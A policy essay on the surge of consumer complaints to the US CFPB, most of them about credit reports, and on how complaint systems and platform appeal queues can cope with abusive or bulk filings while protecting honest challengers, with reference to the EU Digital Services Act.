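Companies that challenge records on consumers' behalf have contributed to a much larger flood of disputes in the United States. Credit bureaus collect people's borrowing records and sell them to lenders, whose software may then refuse a loan because of a mistake in the record. Consumers can dispute an entry with the bureau or the lender that supplied it, or complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator that forwards complaints to the company. Credit-repair firms charge people to improve their credit scores, and some do so by disputing accurate information (ABA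 Banking Journal, 2026).

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) received about 352,400 complaints in 2019, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Credit reporting accounted for 88 percent of the 2025 total. The number of people who complained is smaller, because a consumer can name up to four companies in one session and the CFPB counts a separate complaint for each.

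To explain the increase, the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) mentions credit-repair firms, people who give financial advice on social media, AI agents, and consumers who file further complaints. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports that others think more people have heard of the agency, or that tight budgets make people less willing to overlook a wrongful charge.

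It is hard to tell how many complaints are abusive. In 2025, companies returned about 469,800 complaints because they suspected the consumer of fraud, and 63,200 because an unauthorised third party was involved. Together these make up about 9 percent of the complaints forwarded by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The true share may be higher because some credit-repair firms hide their involvement. But one credit bureau made more than 90 percent of the fraud returns, even though the three largest bureaus receive much the same kind of complaint. The 9 percent figure therefore probably reflects that bureau's policy as well as consumers' behaviour.

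Companies reported giving non-monetary relief, such as correcting a record, in 40 percent of credit-reporting complaints. In some of these cases, deleting an entry may have been cheaper than checking it, but it would be a mistake to dismiss the whole increase in complaints as junk.

### How honest consumers pay for the flood

By mid-2025 the three big credit bureaus were taking more than 50 days on average to respond to complaints. Some of their replies went to more than 1,000 people in nearly identical form. Someone with a real error in their record may lose a house purchase while waiting, then receive a form letter that does not address the error.

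Under a federal rule, a lender does not have to investigate a dispute sent directly to it if it reasonably believes that a credit-repair firm sent the dispute, wrote it for the consumer or supplied the form. The rule also covers non-profits that charge for the same service. It spares lenders a lot of pointless work, but it applies even when the dispute is correct. A consumer who copied a firm's template to report a mistake may get no investigation from the lender, though they can still dispute the entry with the credit bureau.

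In February 2026 the CFPB began requiring consumers to dispute an error with the credit bureau and wait up to 45 days before filing a complaint, and to certify that the complaint is true, according to *CFPB Tightens Complaint Portal Rules for Credit Report Disputes*. The CFPB stops processing a complaint if the bureau indicates that the consumer never raised the matter with it.

This gives the company a say in whether the complaint against it goes ahead. Among the complaints the CFPB studied from January 2024 to June 2025, about 90 percent of consumers said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the credit bureau. Equifax confirmed this in about 37 percent of its cases and TransUnion in about 30 percent, while Experian confirmed it about as often as consumers reported it. Some consumers may have been wrong or untruthful, but differences this large suggest that the bureaus keep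 or search their records differently. Under the new condition, a complaint could fail because the company has no record of an earlier dispute, even if the consumer has proof of it.

The National Consumer Law Center, which defends low-income consumers, calls the new warnings aggressive and the statements people must agree to legally dubious (NCLC's *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026)). In June the CFPB announced further changes, including two-factor login and categories for helpers to state their relationship to the consumer (Orrick's *CFPB announces changes to address 'flaws' in consumer complaint system* (2026)). The relationship categories are the better idea because they let the CFPB treat a daughter differently from a firm that files thousands of complaints. Login checks mainly affect people without a reliable phone. Dean Kaplan, who runs a debt-collection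 agency and might be expected to welcome fewer complaints, thinks the checks will deter legitimate complaints but do little about frivolous ones (National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*).

### What outside challenges do to a full queue

Outsiders can help or get in the way. Suppose a platform's reviewers can handle 1,000 challenges a day. Affected people file 1,000 a day, and 300 of those challenges are right, so the reviewers correct 300 decisions.

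Outsiders then start filing 4,000 challenges a day about other decisions. Only 5 percent of these challenges, or 200, are right. The queue now holds 5,000 challenges, 500 of them right. If the reviewers pick 1,000 at random, they will find about 100 errors. The table compares random selection with two alternatives.

| Daily challenges | Number that are right | Corrections a day | Corrections for affected people who filed |
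|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from affected people | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| The same, plus 4,000 from outsiders | 500 | 100 | 60 |
| The same, but merged: the 4,000 concern only 400 decisions, 20 of them wrong | 320 | 229 | 214 |
| 1,000 from affected people, plus 100 from an expert body that is right 60 percent of the time | 360 | 327 | 273 |

The 4,000 outside filings reduce corrections by two thirds, although 200 of them are valid. Merging duplicates then more than doubles the number of corrections, but the total stays below 300 because outsiders are still right only 5 percent of the time. When reviewers pick challenges at random, outside filings raise the total only if they are right more than 30 percent of the time, the rate for challenges already in the queue.

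The expert body passes that test, but affected people who filed for themselves get 27 fewer corrections a day as a result, while people who may never have heard of the expert body get about 55. The platform would need a tenth more reviewers to correct all 360 errors.

The platform can estimate how accurate outsiders are by having its reviewers read a random sample of their filings. If they read 100 of the 4,000, they would probably find about five that are right, and the reading would take a tenth of a day. They should sample each large sender separately, so that a careful charity isn't judged by a troll's reports.

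Even when few filings are valid, one of them can be very valuable. Suppose an outsider shows that the platform's filter deletes every post containing a harmless dialect word and has wrongly deleted 6,000 posts. Fixing the filter and restoring the posts would correct as many errors as the platform's reviewers would otherwise correct in 20 days. Under random review, though, this filing has only a one-in-five chance of being read the day it arrives. Challenges to a rule therefore need a separate queue, where challengers have to supply several examples of the same error, because a person can check a handful of examples much faster than 6,000 appeals.

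### What the tools block by mistake

Fees discourage people who file carelessly, but they discourage poor people more than rich ones. The GDPR avoids this by allowing regulators to charge only for unfounded or excessive requests. Even then, a fee does not always work. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof mentions complainants who cannot pay, who would appeal against the fee notice to create more work, or who would go on complaining anyway. In these cases, refusing the abusive complaints is better.

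Caps on complaints are easy to apply but also easy to evade. According to noyb, the Austrian authority had allowed each person two complaints a month before the Court's ruling in F R's case. National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* reports that the credit bureaus' trade association wants the CFPB to limit complaints from one phone number. A firm that files thousands of complaints can buy more numbers, so a family that shares a phone, or a legal-aid office that files for its clients, would reach the limit first. If an office must have a cap, the cap should apply separately to each affected person's challenges to the same decision, so that a charity with 500 clients can file for all of them.

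Merging reports of the same decision burdens honest challengers least, provided that the report that matters isn't lost, as a report from the person targeted can be on Meta's platforms. Whoever merges the reports also needs oversight. In 2025, companies returned about 302,200 complaints to the CFPB as duplicates, and one credit bureau accounted for more than 60 percent of them. A second complaint may be a copy, or it may come from someone whose problem the company failed to fix the first time. The CFPB neither publishes these complaints nor counts them in its totals, so outsiders cannot check whether they were really duplicates.

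Notifying the affected person works better against harassment than against flooding. In mass reporting, that person is the author of the post. If a platform tells the author about the accusation before removing the post, the author can explain that the post was a quotation or that an impostor filed the report. But a real abuser also gets time to copy the material or threaten the victim. Platforms should therefore remove threats and intimate images first and hear the author afterwards, while ordinary disputes about hate speech or false accounts can usually wait a day. The notice should not name the person who reported the post.

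Penalties for false filings work only if someone can identify the sender, so they don't work against most networks of fake accounts. They can also make honest people who are unsure of the law hesitate to certify that a complaint is true, while a firm that files thousands will sign without reading. It is fairer to penalise only people who knew that their claim was false or who sent claims in bulk without checking them. Organisations that reject good challenges should face consequences too. Under *Brillen Rottler*, a serial claimant can lose the right to compensation, and a company that wrongly refuses a request may have to pay compensation.

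### Suspending people who abuse the system

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to stop processing reports and complaints for a reasonable period from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. The platform must warn them first. It must consider how many unfounded submissions they made, what share of their total submissions these were, how serious the misuse was and, if possible, what they intended.

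The proportion of challenges that are wrong matters most for organisations. The expert body in the example sends 40 wrong challenges a day, while someone who reports an ex-partner's harmless posts might send five. The expert body looks worse by that count alone, although it is right more often than the affected people themselves.

Very large platforms issued about 1.65 million suspensions for unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025 but only 438 for unfounded reports, according to Maynard's blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which adds up the platforms' own figures. YouTube issued 1.52 million of the suspensions for complaints. In the same period it decided about 7 million complaints and reversed its decision in 9.6 percent of them, compared with 39 percent across all platforms that disclosed results.

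YouTube may receive an unusually large number of junk complaints, or it may call complaints unfounded more readily than other platforms. We cannot tell from the figures which is true because YouTube made both judgements itself, so an outside body should check a sample here too.

Judging by the figures, Article 23 also seems to do little against mass reporting. It targets individuals who abuse the system often, but a group can have a thousand accounts file one false report each. Platforms may close such accounts under their own rules, so the 438 suspensions do not prove that false reporting is rare. But most of the people suspended had complained about a decision, and many were probably contesting the removal of their own posts.

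Suspending a representative can harm many people at once. If a platform stopped processing a charity's complaints because one employee had filed carelessly, hundreds of clients could miss their deadlines without having done anything wrong. The platform should tell each client about the suspension and give them extra time to continue alone or find another representative.
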